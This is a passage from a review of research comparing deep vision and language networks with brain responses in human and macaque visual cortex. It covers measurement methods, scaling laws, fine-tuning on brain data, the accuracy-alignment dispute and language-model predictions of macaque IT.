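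Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well. Networks trained on images alone also did about as well as networks trained to match images with captions. Changing the training images had the largest and most consistent effect on prediction. Many networks scored similarly high even though their internal representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues concluded that the standard methods for linking networks to brains may be too flexible.

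In a smaller, earlier study, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021) compared 72 networks across 16 visual regions and found that architecture matters little. Transformers and MLP-mixers, which lack the convolutions that earlier vision models relied on, fitted the brain about as well as convolutional networks. But the training task had clear effects, and classifiers and self-supervised networks predicted the brain better than networks trained on other tasks.

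This seems to contradict the later finding that training objectives match the brain about equally well. The likely explanation is that the objectives compared there all require a rich description of the picture, while tasks such as edge detection require much less. In Dwivedi and colleagues' comparison, networks trained to detect edges matched early visual areas best and did less well in ventral ones.

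*Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, by Yang, Gee and Shi, shows that the differences between training objectives can be small. The researchers compared how well vision transformers of the same base size predicted brain responses from three NSD participants. Their readout learns, for each voxel, which layers and which part of the image to use. The mean raw R² was 0.131 for CLIP, 0.128 for DINOv2, 0.128 for MAE (which learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture), 0.127 for MoCo v3 (another self-supervised network) and 0.121 for an ImageNet classifier. SAM, which learns to outline objects, scored lowest, at 0.111. All the scores are low partly because the researchers predicted responses to single viewings, which are noisy.

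CLIP and DINOv2 trained on about 140 million images each. MAE, MoCo v3 and the classifier trained only on ImageNet but still scored within 0.01 of CLIP. Training-set size made a larger difference between two otherwise identical CLIP networks, which scored 0.117 with 14 million image-text pairs and 0.083 with 1.4 million. This comparison varied the number of images but not their content, so it supports only part of the claim that training images matter most.

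These networks predict the brain almost equally well but differ greatly in how they correspond to it. Yang and colleagues measured whether later visual areas draw on later layers. Their slope would be 1 if V1 used the first layer, the body area EBA used the last, and the areas between them used layers in proportion, and 0 if there were no such order. The slope was 0.50 for CLIP, 0.41 for DINOv2, 0.39 for the ImageNet classifier, 0.32 for MAE and 0.15 for SAM. SAM predicts the brain only slightly less well than the others, although the order of its layers bears little relation to the order of the visual areas. CLIP and DINOv2 did well in face and body areas but worse in early ones, while MAE and SAM did the reverse, a difference hidden by averaging over the whole visual cortex.

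### Why a regression narrows the gaps

Suppose that a brain area responds to three independent features of a scene. People account for 60% of the variance in its responses, places for 30% and food for 10%. If distances are sums of squared differences, if the features have similarly shaped distributions, and if a Pearson correlation compares the two matrices, then the RSA score depends only on how each system divides its variance:

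RSA score = Σaₖbₖ / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²)

Here aₖ is the share of the brain area's variance due to feature k, and bₖ is the share of the network's variance due to the same feature. The table applies this to three imaginary networks. The last column assumes enough clean data to fit the regression well.

| Network | People, places, food | RSA score | Explainable variance predicted by an encoding model |
|---|---|---|---|
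| Roughly the right proportions | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.98 | 100% |
| Proportions reversed | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.46 | 100% |
| No food feature | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.99 | 90% |

The encoding model gives the same score to the two networks that have all three features. RSA gives those two very different scores, but it gives the highest score to the network that lacks one of the features. The two measures therefore rank the networks in nearly opposite orders, even without noise or error.

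Networks trained on varied natural images probably share most of the features that high-level areas respond to, and differ mainly in how much of their activity each feature accounts for. If so, their encoding scores will be close together and their RSA scores further apart. This would explain why different architectures did equally well after fitting in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, by Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the gains from fitting, because Conwell and colleagues found in the 2021 comparison that reweighting raised scores substantially and that the fitted weights predicted responses to thousands of new images just as well.

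A regression can still show that a model lacks information. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) fitted encoding models to four NSD participants' responses, using 500 images for fitting and another 500 for testing. In early visual cortex, text-only language models given captions had a mean correlation of 0.178, against 0.335 for image networks. Captions contain little information about where a picture's edges are, so no choice of weights could make up the difference. The gap was much smaller in occipitotemporal cortex, which contains the object, face, body and place areas, at 0.332 against 0.365.

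A clearly lower encoding score is good evidence that a network lacks information the area carries, or holds it in a form that a linear readout cannot reach. Similar encoding scores are weak evidence that two networks resemble the brain in the same way. A higher RSA score suggests that a network divides its activity more like the area does, but it can also come from doing well on the one or two distinctions that dominate the area's variance. A family that led on both measures would have a much stronger claim to matching the brain better than one that led on only one.

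### Training on a handful of labels

Mehta and Bonner's comparison of broad and narrow training categories shows how much the choice of measure can matter. To make the broad categories, they ran all the ImageNet photographs through a trained network, such as CLIP, and found the principal components of its responses. They split the photographs in half at the median of the first component, then again at the median of the second, and so on, so three splits give eight categories and six give 64. With CLIP, the first split roughly separates natural things from manufactured ones.

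They then trained networks from scratch on about a million photographs, using between 2 and 64 of these classes. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same photographs with the usual 1,000 categories. A label carries at most three bits when there are eight classes and about ten bits when there are 1,000.

On plain RSA, the network trained on eight classes matched or beat the one trained on 1,000 categories, both in the human ventral stream and in macaque IT. In the human data, the result also held for three larger architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer). The eight-class network also matched people's judgements of object similarity better than any of the ready-made networks tested, including CLIP and DINOv3.

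With encoding models, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-category network from eight classes and matched it by 32, but did not exceed it. The imaginary networks above may explain this. Training on broad classes pushes those classes far apart in the network, so broad distinctions account for more of its variance, as they apparently do in the ventral stream. The 1,000-category network contains the same distinctions, but they account for less of its variance, and a regression can give them more weight. Keeping only that network's leading principal components did not close the gap in RSA, presumably because this removes the weaker directions without rebalancing the stronger ones.

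Because the labels came from trained networks, some of CLIP's knowledge may have entered through them. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes aligned with the human ventral stream as well as the 1,000-category network did, but slightly less well than the one trained on CLIP's eight classes, so CLIP's knowledge probably helped a little. Coarse groups taken from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, did less well, beating the 1,000 categories in the ventral stream only when there were 57 groups.

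The most informative control used labels based on raw pixels, which split the photographs by features such as brightness. Networks trained on these labels had the same architecture, photographs and number of classes as the others, but they matched high-level areas less well than an untrained network did. Training on natural images is therefore not enough if the labels separate the images by the wrong features. The experiment also makes it less likely that Doerig and colleagues' caption-trained networks did well only because their target was so detailed, since a three-bit label can do as well as a ten-bit one. The kind of distinctions in the training target may matter more than the amount of detail.

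### Predicting the next glimpse

People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, so they take in a scene as a series of glimpses. Each glimpse partly predicts the next. Bathroom tiles make a sink likely, and an upward glance from a car usually lands on sky. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning these regularities without labels or captions could produce brain-like representations.

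They used DeepGaze III, a model of where people look, to generate sequences of seven fixations on each of about 115,000 COCO photographs, none of which were among the 515 used for testing. At each fixation, they cropped a square about three degrees of visual angle across and passed it through a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR, which they did not train further. A second network, with a memory that carries information from one glimpse to the next, received the resulting embedding and predicted the embedding of the next glimpse. Training pulled each prediction towards the true next glimpse and pushed it away from other glimpses of the same scene and of other scenes.

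Thorat and colleagues scored each network by how much of the variance (R²) in the ventral region's dissimilarity matrix the network's own matrix explained, averaged over the eight NSD participants. The best glimpse network reached 0.23, while the glimpse embeddings it received as input reached only about 0.10. The best ready-made network was EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, at 0.19. With only one predictor, R² is the square of an ordinary RSA correlation, so these scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.48, 0.32 and 0.44.

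The most direct comparison of training objectives used the same architecture, COCO photographs and frozen ResNet-50 throughout. Networks trained to name the objects in the whole scene scored 0.14, and networks trained to predict MPNet's embeddings of the scene's captions scored 0.16. The objective made a clear difference here, unlike in the 2024 comparison of 224 networks. But the score doesn't reweight the networks' features, and Mehta and Bonner's result suggests that an encoding model, which does, might narrow the gap.

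The advantage also depends on the frozen network. The best glimpse network scored 0.18 when the frozen network was trained on ImageNet labels instead of with SimCLR, and 0.15 when it was DINOv2, both below EfficientNet-B3. When the researchers trained the image network itself by glimpse prediction, it did not match the brain meaningfully, possibly because COCO has too few photographs to learn good features from scratch. Predicting glimpses improved features already learned with another objective, but nobody has shown that it can produce them alone.

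Realistic eye movements accounted for much of the gain. Networks trained on glimpses from random places still scored about 0.04 higher than their input, and using the locations and order that DeepGaze III predicted added about another 0.09. Giving the network the next eye movement made its predictions more accurate but lowered the best score from 0.23 to 0.20, which fits the task-learning view less well. Thorat and colleagues suggest that the NSD responses may reflect which things occur together in a scene more than where they are, perhaps because the participants kept their eyes on a central dot.

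Thorat and colleagues also tested whether the other networks explained anything that the glimpse network missed. EfficientNet-B3 added only 0.019 to the variance explained, and the matched networks trained on objects and captions added essentially nothing. Networks trained on very different objectives appear to capture much the same part of the brain's similarity structure, as the convergence view predicts. Thorat and colleagues think this shared part is knowledge of which parts of scenes go together.

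### The families side by side

The table gives scores for each family from three studies. The correlations in the first column are raw, according to *Is visual cortex really “language-aligned”?* (Conwell, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same work. The columns use different measures, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Ranges run from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring network in a family.

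| Family | Conwell and colleagues: mean raw r, occipitotemporal cortex | Yang and colleagues: mean raw R², visual cortex | Thorat and colleagues: R² between dissimilarity matrices, ventral region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Not tested | 0.121 (ImageNet labels), 0.111 (SAM) | 0.13–0.19 (10 networks) |
| Self-supervised | 0.365 (mean of 13 networks) | 0.127–0.128 (3 networks) | 0.07–0.15 (18 networks) |
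| Image-text | 0.365 (mean of 10 networks) | 0.131 (CLIP) | 0.09–0.17 (6 networks) |
| Text-only, given captions | 0.332 (mean of 16 networks) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Image network trained on caption embeddings | Not tested | Not tested | 0.13 |
| Next-glimpse prediction | Not tested | Not tested | 0.10–0.23 (12 versions) |

No ready-made family scores clearly highest in all three columns. In the RSA column, where the scores are most spread out, the ranges of the image-based families overlap, and scores vary more within each family than between the families' best members. Among the ResNet-50s in that study, the version trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.13, the SimCLR version 0.12 and CLIP's version 0.11. The first two were also trained on the same images, and the difference between labels and self-supervision there was only 0.01.

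Architecture made a larger difference in the same column. EfficientNet-B3 scored 0.19 and the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.13, though both learned ImageNet's labels from its photographs. In all three EfficientNets tested, the best layer was in a small side branch that averages each feature over the whole picture, which a standard ResNet-50 does not have. Averaging away position may happen to bring the network's proportions closer to the brain's. Some design details can therefore affect plain RSA scores, even though convolutional networks and transformers score about the same.

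Some studies nevertheless report that one model family clearly matches the brain best, as Wang and colleagues did for CLIP in *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, report that recent work has found a similar advantage for CLIP-like networks on the underside of the occipital and temporal lobes. They caution that such comparisons are hard to interpret because the networks are black boxes, so they add evidence from brain lesions.

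CLIP's advantage over a standard classifier is probably real, but it does not conflict much with the tie that Conwell and colleagues found, because the two models were also trained on different images. In the preprint of their paper, *natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models*, Wang and colleagues attributed the advantage to the diversity of the larger datasets as well as feedback from language. The two teams agree that the training images matter, but they disagree about how much captions add when the images are the same.

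The caption-trained networks that outscored 13 others in Doerig and colleagues' comparison are a different case, because the researchers had controlled for several differences in training. Thorat and colleagues, including Doerig, ran a comparison on the same 515 photographs. In it, the caption-trained network scored 0.13, no better than the ImageNet ResNet-50 or the better of two CLIP vision transformers, and well below EfficientNet-B3.

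The choice of layer probably explains much of the change, because the later comparison tried every layer, not just the one before the output, and reported the best. It also tried both the whole picture and its central part, and most of the other networks did better with the central part. Picking the best layer on the test images inflates scores, especially for deep networks. Even so, the caption-trained network's lead depended on how the researchers tested its competitors.

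### What would separate the task-learning and convergence views

On both views, a network trained well on varied natural images should match high-level areas fairly well. The views differ about networks trained on a demanding task that is of no use to an animal, such as guessing the country where a photograph was taken. That task requires detailed knowledge of buildings, plants, clothing and road signs that no macaque or infant needs. To test this, researchers could train one copy of an architecture to guess the country and another to recognise objects, using the same photographs for both.

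If the task-learning view is right, the country network should fall clearly short in object, face and body areas, and should stay behind after a regression reweights its features. If the convergence view is right, it should catch up as long as the task requires a broad enough description of the pictures. Mehta and Bonner's control does not settle this because a network can predict its pixel labels from brightness and colour without learning much about the scene.

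A second test would be whether some features arise from only one training objective. If learning the layout of rooms shaped the place areas, a network trained on layout should explain part of the PPA's responses that networks trained on other tasks cannot. On the convergence view, this extra part should be close to zero in every area. Chen and Bonner found almost no brain-like dimensions that were specific to a few networks, and competing networks explained little beyond what the glimpse network already did.

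But both results concern fairly large regions, where averaging could hide a feature that matters only to the PPA. Finding the extra share in the predicted area, in new participants, and with both RSA and encoding models would be strong evidence for the task-learning view. Failing to find it in small areas with low noise would support the convergence view much more than another near-tie between encoding scores would.

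## How strong the match is and whether larger models improve it

Networks from different families get similar scores, but that does not show how good the scores are. Gokce and colleagues make the scores easier to judge by applying one procedure to eight datasets: three of macaque recordings, two of human fMRI, and three of electrical or magnetic activity measured from outside the head. The table below covers their linear readout and the readout that did best overall, an attention readout shared between participants.

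Squaring a noise-normalised correlation gives roughly the share of the explainable variance that a network predicts.

| Dataset | Linear readout, r | Share of explainable variance | Shared attention readout, r | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVSD (macaque V1, V4 and IT) | 0.801 | 64% | 0.846 | 72% |
| Brain-Score recordings (macaque V4 and IT) | 0.71 | 51% | Not tested | Not tested |
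| NSD (human, 28 regions) | 0.693 | 48% | 0.724 | 52% |
| THINGS-fMRI (human, 28 regions) | 0.458 | 21% | 0.487 | 24% |

The true shares are probably a little higher, because these were calculated from averaged correlations. All four rows include early or middle visual areas, so none is a score for high-level cortex alone.

Mineault's figure of about half of the variance in IT means half of the explainable variance, and the table supports it for the Brain-Score recordings. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) gives the same figure for the best networks on Brain-Score's IT data. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues' network already explained about half in both IT and V4, using data from the experiment that produced the Brain-Score recordings. The methods differ slightly, but there has been little progress on these recordings in more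 than a decade. The 72% for TVSD is consistent with this, because that figure includes V1 and comes from a more flexible readout fitted to about eight times as many images.

Half of the explainable variance can be a small part of the total. A typical NSD voxel has a noise ceiling of 36%, so a network that predicts 52% of its explainable variance predicts about 19% of its total variance.

The low score for THINGS-fMRI is probably due more to the data than to the networks. Noise normalisation corrects for noise in the test responses but not in the responses used to fit the readout. THINGS participants saw each fitting image once, whereas NSD participants saw most of theirs three times. Noisier fitting data make the weights less accurate, which lowers the score even if the network's features are good.

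Another way to judge a network's score is to compare it with how well one person's brain responses predict another's. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) did this using fMRI responses from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. It compared 47 image and video networks with the brain, then repeated the comparison with other participants' responses in place of the network's. With linear regression, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as other people's responses did in almost all brain areas, but with RSA they did not reach that level.

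The regression result is less impressive than it sounds because a network's response to a clip contains no measurement noise, while another person's scan does. A network can therefore be the better predictor without being organised more like the brain. The result does show that the best networks can no longer be distinguished from another person's brain by this test.

### What happens as training grows

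In language modelling, researchers can predict quite accurately how much a network will improve if they enlarge it or train it on more data. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) tested whether brain alignment follows similar rules. They trained more than 600 networks from scratch, varying the networks' width and depth and the amount of training data, from one image per category to all of ImageNet or ecoset. Gokce and colleagues (2026) tested the same networks on eight datasets, including the macaque recordings from the 2024 study, so the two studies are only partly independent.

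Both studies fit curves to the scores. The 2026 version is

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

S is the alignment score. X is one of three measures of scale: the number of training images, the number of parameters, or the compute, which the researchers estimate as the number of training images times the calculations needed to process one. E is the plateau, the score the curve approaches as X grows without limit. A sets how far below the plateau small networks start, and α sets how quickly the gap closes. The term 10^λ keeps the curve nearly flat while X is much smaller than 10^λ, because some architectures improve very little until they have had a fair amount of training.

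The table shows a made-up curve with E = 0.60, A = 5, α = 0.3 and λ = 4, where X is the number of training images.

| Training images | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 | – |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The formula allows a plateau, E, as high as 1. Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau of 1 for behaviour, using a benchmark that compares which objects networks and primates confuse. The neural scores, averaged over macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT, plateaued at 0.48, which is a correlation, not the share of variance explained.

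In the neural curve, the exponent α is 0.16, so each tenfold increase in compute closes about 31% of the remaining distance to 0.48. Behavioural alignment keeps improving, but very slowly, because α is only 0.06 in that curve. Halving the distance to a perfect score would take about 100,000 times as much compute.

Gokce and colleagues found that the match plateaued in all eight datasets. The plateau was highest for NSD and TVSD and lowest for the electrical and magnetic recordings. Adding training images improved the match more than adding parameters did, and the gains from adding parameters ended earlier. Using the Brain-Score data, Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that the best way to use ten times as much compute is to train on about five times as many images and double the number of parameters.

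The kind of training image also matters. In the earlier study, networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, scored below the curve for general object datasets, and training on 1.2 million handwritten digits hardly raised the scores. This agrees with Conwell and colleagues' finding that the training images had the most consistent effect on alignment.

Gokce and colleagues fitted the curves to networks trained on at most 1.4 million images, which is few by current standards. They therefore checked the curves against 12 larger networks they had not used for fitting, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. These had up to 846 million parameters and were trained on up to 2.2 billion images, and they still followed the predicted curves. Three unusual additions had similar average scores: a ResNet trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input, the video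 model V-JEPA 2, and Qwen3-VL-2B, a chat model that accepts images. Qwen3-VL-2B scored highest of the three on the fMRI data, but more parameters did not consistently bring a better match.

Architecture matters most when there is little training. The convolutional networks ResNet and EfficientNet match macaque recordings fairly well even before training, and the shallow recurrent network CORnet-S reached a high average score after training on very few images. Vision transformers and ConvNeXts start lower, but the gaps narrow with more training, and vision transformers can overtake CORnet-S. A convolutional network's design gives it some useful structure, such as treating every part of the image alike, which a transformer has to learn from examples.

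The gains from scale also increase along the ventral stream, with Gokce and Schrimpf finding larger gains in IT than in V4, and larger gains in V4 than in V2 and V1. The untrained networks already score high in early areas, which helps explain this pattern because it leaves less for training to add.

Other studies find that size still helps a little. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) trained four sizes of DINOv3 on the same 1.7 billion images and compared them with brain responses in NSD. The raw correlation, averaged over voxels across the cortex, rose from 0.096 with 21 million parameters to 0.101, 0.105 and 0.107 with 1.1 billion. The differences were statistically reliable, but each roughly fourfold increase in size added less than the one before. Most of the gain was in areas well outside the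 visual cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex, and V1 and V2 gained less.

Larger models can also appear to match the brain better because of how the match is measured. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares fMRI with video and language models by the overlap of nearest neighbours, the measure that Huh and colleagues used. The raw scores changed with model size, but within each model family the level expected by chance changed almost identically. This is probably because both the brain's responses and a larger model's embeddings change smoothly over time, so neighbouring moments look alike in both. The problem mainly affects continuous recordings and should matter much less for NSD, where participants saw separate photographs and the usual score comes from predictions for new images.

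### Training on brain data

If more photographs no longer help, another option is to train the network on brain responses. Gokce and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, fitted a linear readout for each brain area, and froze the readouts. They then adjusted the networks to predict the responses better, alternating batches of brain data with batches of ImageNet to preserve the networks' ability to classify images.

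The gains were consistent but small, at most about 0.01 to 0.02 in noise-normalised correlation. For a small vision transformer (ViT-S), the average across all datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. On NSD, using all of the available tuning data instead of 1% raised the score from 0.693 to 0.700, or about one percentage point of the explainable variance.

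Even so, the changes seem to reflect something real about the brain. Tuning on one dataset usually improved scores on others, including those recorded with different equipment or from a different species. Shuffling which responses went with which images before tuning lowered the scores. Tuning on higher areas helped more than tuning on early ones, and the gains kept growing with more brain data. But ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt gained little or got worse, and tuning with too large a learning rate did much more harm than good.

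Mulrooney, Li and Brockmeier (2026), in *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex*, found instead that tuning AlexNet to brain responses improved prediction most in the early areas, V1 to V4. They tuned 280 copies, one for each area in each hemisphere of each NSD participant, so that a photograph's features resembled the response it evoked more than the responses to other photographs. All the tuned copies classified images less accurately than the original, especially those tuned on early areas.

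The results probably differ because the teams tested their networks differently. Mulrooney and colleagues scored each copy on the area it was tuned for, whereas Gokce and colleagues scored their tuned networks on all areas and datasets. A network that specialises in V1 may predict V1 better without predicting other areas any better. AlexNet's object training may also have left more room for improvement in early areas than a modern transformer's training did.

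Tuning networks to predict brain responses produces larger gains. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) tuned nine networks that process video, sound and text to predict whole-brain responses to episodes of *Friends*. The networks had 4.7 to 104 billion parameters. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of corrections. Raw correlations between predicted and measured responses rose by 0.032 to 0.066, with the largest gains in parietal and visual areas. In the network they studied most closely, tuning all 20 billion weights did no better than learning 8.9 million corrections.

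Most of the gain carried over to a participant left out of the tuning, so the tuning captured something that people share. But these are raw correlations for films with sound, and tuning also made the networks rely more on the audio, so the gains cannot be compared directly with those Gokce and colleagues found for still photographs. Ying and colleagues describe network size as only weakly related to the score, though the correlation was 0.71 before tuning and 0.60 after. Nine networks are too few to establish how strong the relation is.

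### More data for fitting the readout

The most effective way to raise a score is to fit the readout on more images. Gokce and colleagues varied the number of image–response pairs, F, used to fit the linear weights, and scores rose steadily in every dataset. They fitted a simpler curve, S = E − AF^−α, to estimate the score with unlimited data. The curve approached about 0.8 for NSD and a little over 0.9 for TVSD. It approached 1.0 for THINGS-fMRI and the electrical and magnetic recordings, but those curves extend far beyond the data, so their limits are guesses.

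Like a better readout, more fitting images raise the score only by improving the estimate of how to combine the network's features, so we learn little about the network from the increase. A study with 9,000 fitting images will therefore report a stronger match than one with 1,000, even if both use the same network and the same person's brain.

With the linear readout, the score on NSD is 0.693, or 48% of the explainable variance, and the curve suggests that unlimited fitting data would raise this to about 64%. If that is right, about a third of the gap between the network and the brain is due to too little fitting data. The rest comes from what the network lacks or what a linear readout cannot capture.

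### The dispute over accuracy

Brain-Score results from 2018 had already shown that ImageNet accuracy stopped being a good guide to alignment above about 70%. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim that the most accurate networks predict IT worse than less accurate ones.

Linsley and colleagues first found this pattern in three IT datasets on the Brain-Score website, and then tested 135 networks on new recordings from two macaques. The neurons were in patches of IT that respond to faces, though they also responded to other objects. Each animal viewed only 14 photographs, but the experimenters moved the point where it had to look so that different parts of each photograph fell in the neurons' receptive fields. This produced a map of which parts of each photograph drove each neuron. They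 predicted these maps from the networks' features and scored the predictions on a photograph left out of the fitting.

The best scores for predicting the neurons' responses fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. For example, a ResNet with 84.9% accuracy did no better than a small ConvNeXt with 74.3%. Self-supervision, more training images and training against misleading inputs made no difference. The highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background, while the neurons responded to faces, objects and things that tend to accompany faces.

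The 2025 paper extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. Of these, 111 classified images about as accurately as people and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a very accurate network released in 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

This appears to contradict the scaling studies. Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate networks matched the brain better in all 84 area-by-dataset combinations they tested. The correlation between accuracy and alignment was higher in later areas. For ImageNet-trained networks on TVSD, it rose from 0.62 in V1 to 0.82 in IT. The correlation was still about 0.7 among networks with at least 40% accuracy, which they present as evidence that alignment keeps rising with accuracy among accurate networks.

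But the two groups mean different things by "accurate". Linsley and colleagues agree that alignment rises until accuracy reaches about 70%, so a set of networks that starts at 40% includes many for which both sides expect an increase. Gokce and colleagues also produced much of the variation in accuracy by training networks on fewer images. A ResNet with 45% accuracy in their collection matches IT poorly, perhaps only because it has not learned enough. Linsley and colleagues compared finished networks from a decade of computer vision, where the last few points of accuracy come from larger inputs, extra training data and other improvements that may have nothing to do with the brain.

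Linsley and colleagues draw their trend lines through the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, not the average. The best of a large group will usually score higher than the best of a small group, even if the groups are equally good on average. Suppose networks' scores average 0.45 at every level of accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of 100 networks would score about 0.53, and the best of 10 about 0.50. A line through the best networks would then slope downwards wherever there were fewer networks, even though accuracy had no effect. This could exaggerate a decline at the very top, where only four networks beat people, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

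The choice of recordings cannot fully explain the dispute, because Linsley and colleagues also report a decline on the IT recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf used. But the two groups predict neural responses differently. Linsley and colleagues follow the original Brain-Score method, which first condenses a network's features into a few components, while Gokce and colleagues use ridge regression on 30,000 features. A large network that spreads the relevant information over many directions may score lower under the first method. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both methods on the same accurate networks.

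A decline also appears with a different measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) decodes category decisions from both the network and the neurons, then measures how closely the strength of the evidence agrees from image to image. Among 43 networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, those with higher accuracy agreed less with V4 and IT (a correlation of −0.70), so differences in training data cannot explain this decline. Networks trained to resist misleading inputs also scored lower on this measure, but Gokce and Schrimpf found that such training raised regression scores. The two measures evidently capture different things, so a decline on one is not evidence of a decline on the other.

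The best-supported claim, which both sides could accept, is that above about 70% accuracy, further gains no longer improve the match with IT. Among the more accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues tested, neither size, training data nor architecture explained the differences in alignment, as would be expected on a plateau. Whether alignment declines at higher accuracies probably depends on the networks included and the measure used.

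The groups also disagree about behaviour, again because they measure different things. Gokce and Schrimpf compared which objects networks and primates confuse, and found that the match keeps improving with scale. Linsley and colleagues compared which parts of a picture matter for recognition, using parts that people had marked in an online game called ClickMe. They found that the most accurate networks increasingly relied on other parts, such as backgrounds. A network's mistakes can therefore become more human-like even while it uses different evidence than people do.

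Linsley and colleagues also showed that these architectures are not limited to low IT scores. They trained six networks on ImageNet with an added penalty for relying on parts of the picture that people had not marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons in both monkeys significantly better than the best ordinary network did, without losing accuracy. The added information came from human behaviour rather than brain recordings, which suggests that the parts of a picture a network relies on matter more than the network's size.

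### What the plateau means for the convergence view

The scaling studies partly support the convergence view's prediction that networks will become more alike as they grow. Architectures that start far apart end up with similar scores, and Gokce and colleagues suggest that training on natural images pushes them towards a common kind of representation. But similar scores are weak evidence of a shared representation, as with the near-ties between model families.

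Scores level off well below the noise ceiling, even for networks trained on more than a thousand times as many images as those used to fit the curves. This is a more serious problem for the strongest reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which implies that large networks and the brain are converging on the same representation. If they were, scores should keep approaching the ceiling as networks grow. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains "are not on a path to convergence", and notes that the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo remarked on the weakening match in newer networks as early as 2018.

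Defenders of the convergence view have two reasonable replies. The first is that part of the gap comes from measurement, since more fitting data or a better readout raises the score without changing the network. Measurement cannot explain the whole gap, because the estimated score for NSD with unlimited fitting data is still only about 0.8. The second is that the networks were trained on a narrow range of internet photographs, while brains learn from years of moving images, sound and action. Training on more of the same photographs might then lead networks to a representation that they share with one another but only partly with the brain.

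The results of tuning favour a weaker version of the view. Training large networks on brain responses produces small gains that carry over to other people, species and recording methods, which should not happen if the networks had already reached the brain's representation. The networks therefore still lack features that brains have in common, or have those features in the wrong proportions. The gains may be small because little is missing or because today's brain datasets are too small to supply what is missing. Gokce and colleagues found no sign of the gains levelling off as they added brain data, which points to the second explanation.

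## Whether the match with language models comes from language

Doerig and colleagues found that caption embeddings predict high-level visual cortex, and some researchers took this as a sign that language shapes how people see. Macaques offer a fairly direct check because their IT cortex resembles the human high-level areas but they have no language. If language produces the match, a language model should predict macaque IT poorly. A good match in macaques would show that a brain does not need language to have a format like that of caption embeddings. It would not refute Doerig and colleagues' main claim, because caption embeddings could still be a convenient format for describing what these areas do.

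### The same photographs in two species

In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues showed six macaques the 1,000 photographs that all NSD participants were meant to see. Five had electrodes in IT, which picked up 394 units, and the sixth had electrodes in V1, which picked up 34. Each photograph appeared for 150 milliseconds while the animal kept its eyes on a point for a reward, and each animal saw it about 20 to 40 times. The human data came from the four NSD participants who had seen all 1,000 photographs three times. To represent each photograph in a language model, Conwell and colleagues averaged the model's embeddings of its five COCO captions.

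The encoding models were fitted and tested in the same way for both species. The scores below are raw correlations, with no noise ceiling correction for either species. The last column gives the language models' score divided by the image networks' score.

| Area | Image networks | Image-text models | Text-only models, given captions | Text-only as a share of image networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
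| Human occipitotemporal cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 | 91% |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 | 77% |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 | 53% |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 | 31% |

Language models predicted macaque IT well but did much worse in early visual areas in both species. Training on captions gave the image-text models no advantage in macaque IT or in human high-level cortex. The macaque scores are not directly comparable with the human ones, because averaging over many more viewings removes more noise.

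The language models that predicted human cortex best also tended to predict macaque IT best. The rank correlation was 0.64 across the 16 language models, compared with 0.53 across the 13 image networks. So whatever makes one language model match human cortex better than another mostly makes it match macaque IT better too, and it can't be something found only in the brains of language users.

In recordings from two of the macaques, the accuracy of language models and image networks rose and fell almost exactly together over the first half second, with the image networks more accurate by a steady margin from about 100 to 350 milliseconds. If language models captured something more conceptual than image networks do, their accuracy might have peaked later in the response.

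### What the two species share

Conwell and colleagues then looked for a part of the human response that only language could explain. They predicted each human voxel's response from three sources: the macaque IT recordings, the image network that best predicted human high-level cortex (a ResNet-50 trained with DINO), and the language model that best predicted it (a version of MPNet). They fitted all seven combinations and used variance partitioning to separate the sources' unique and shared contributions. They also ran the reverse analysis, predicting macaque IT from human cortex and the two models.

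| Which predictors can explain it | Human high-level cortex | Macaque IT |
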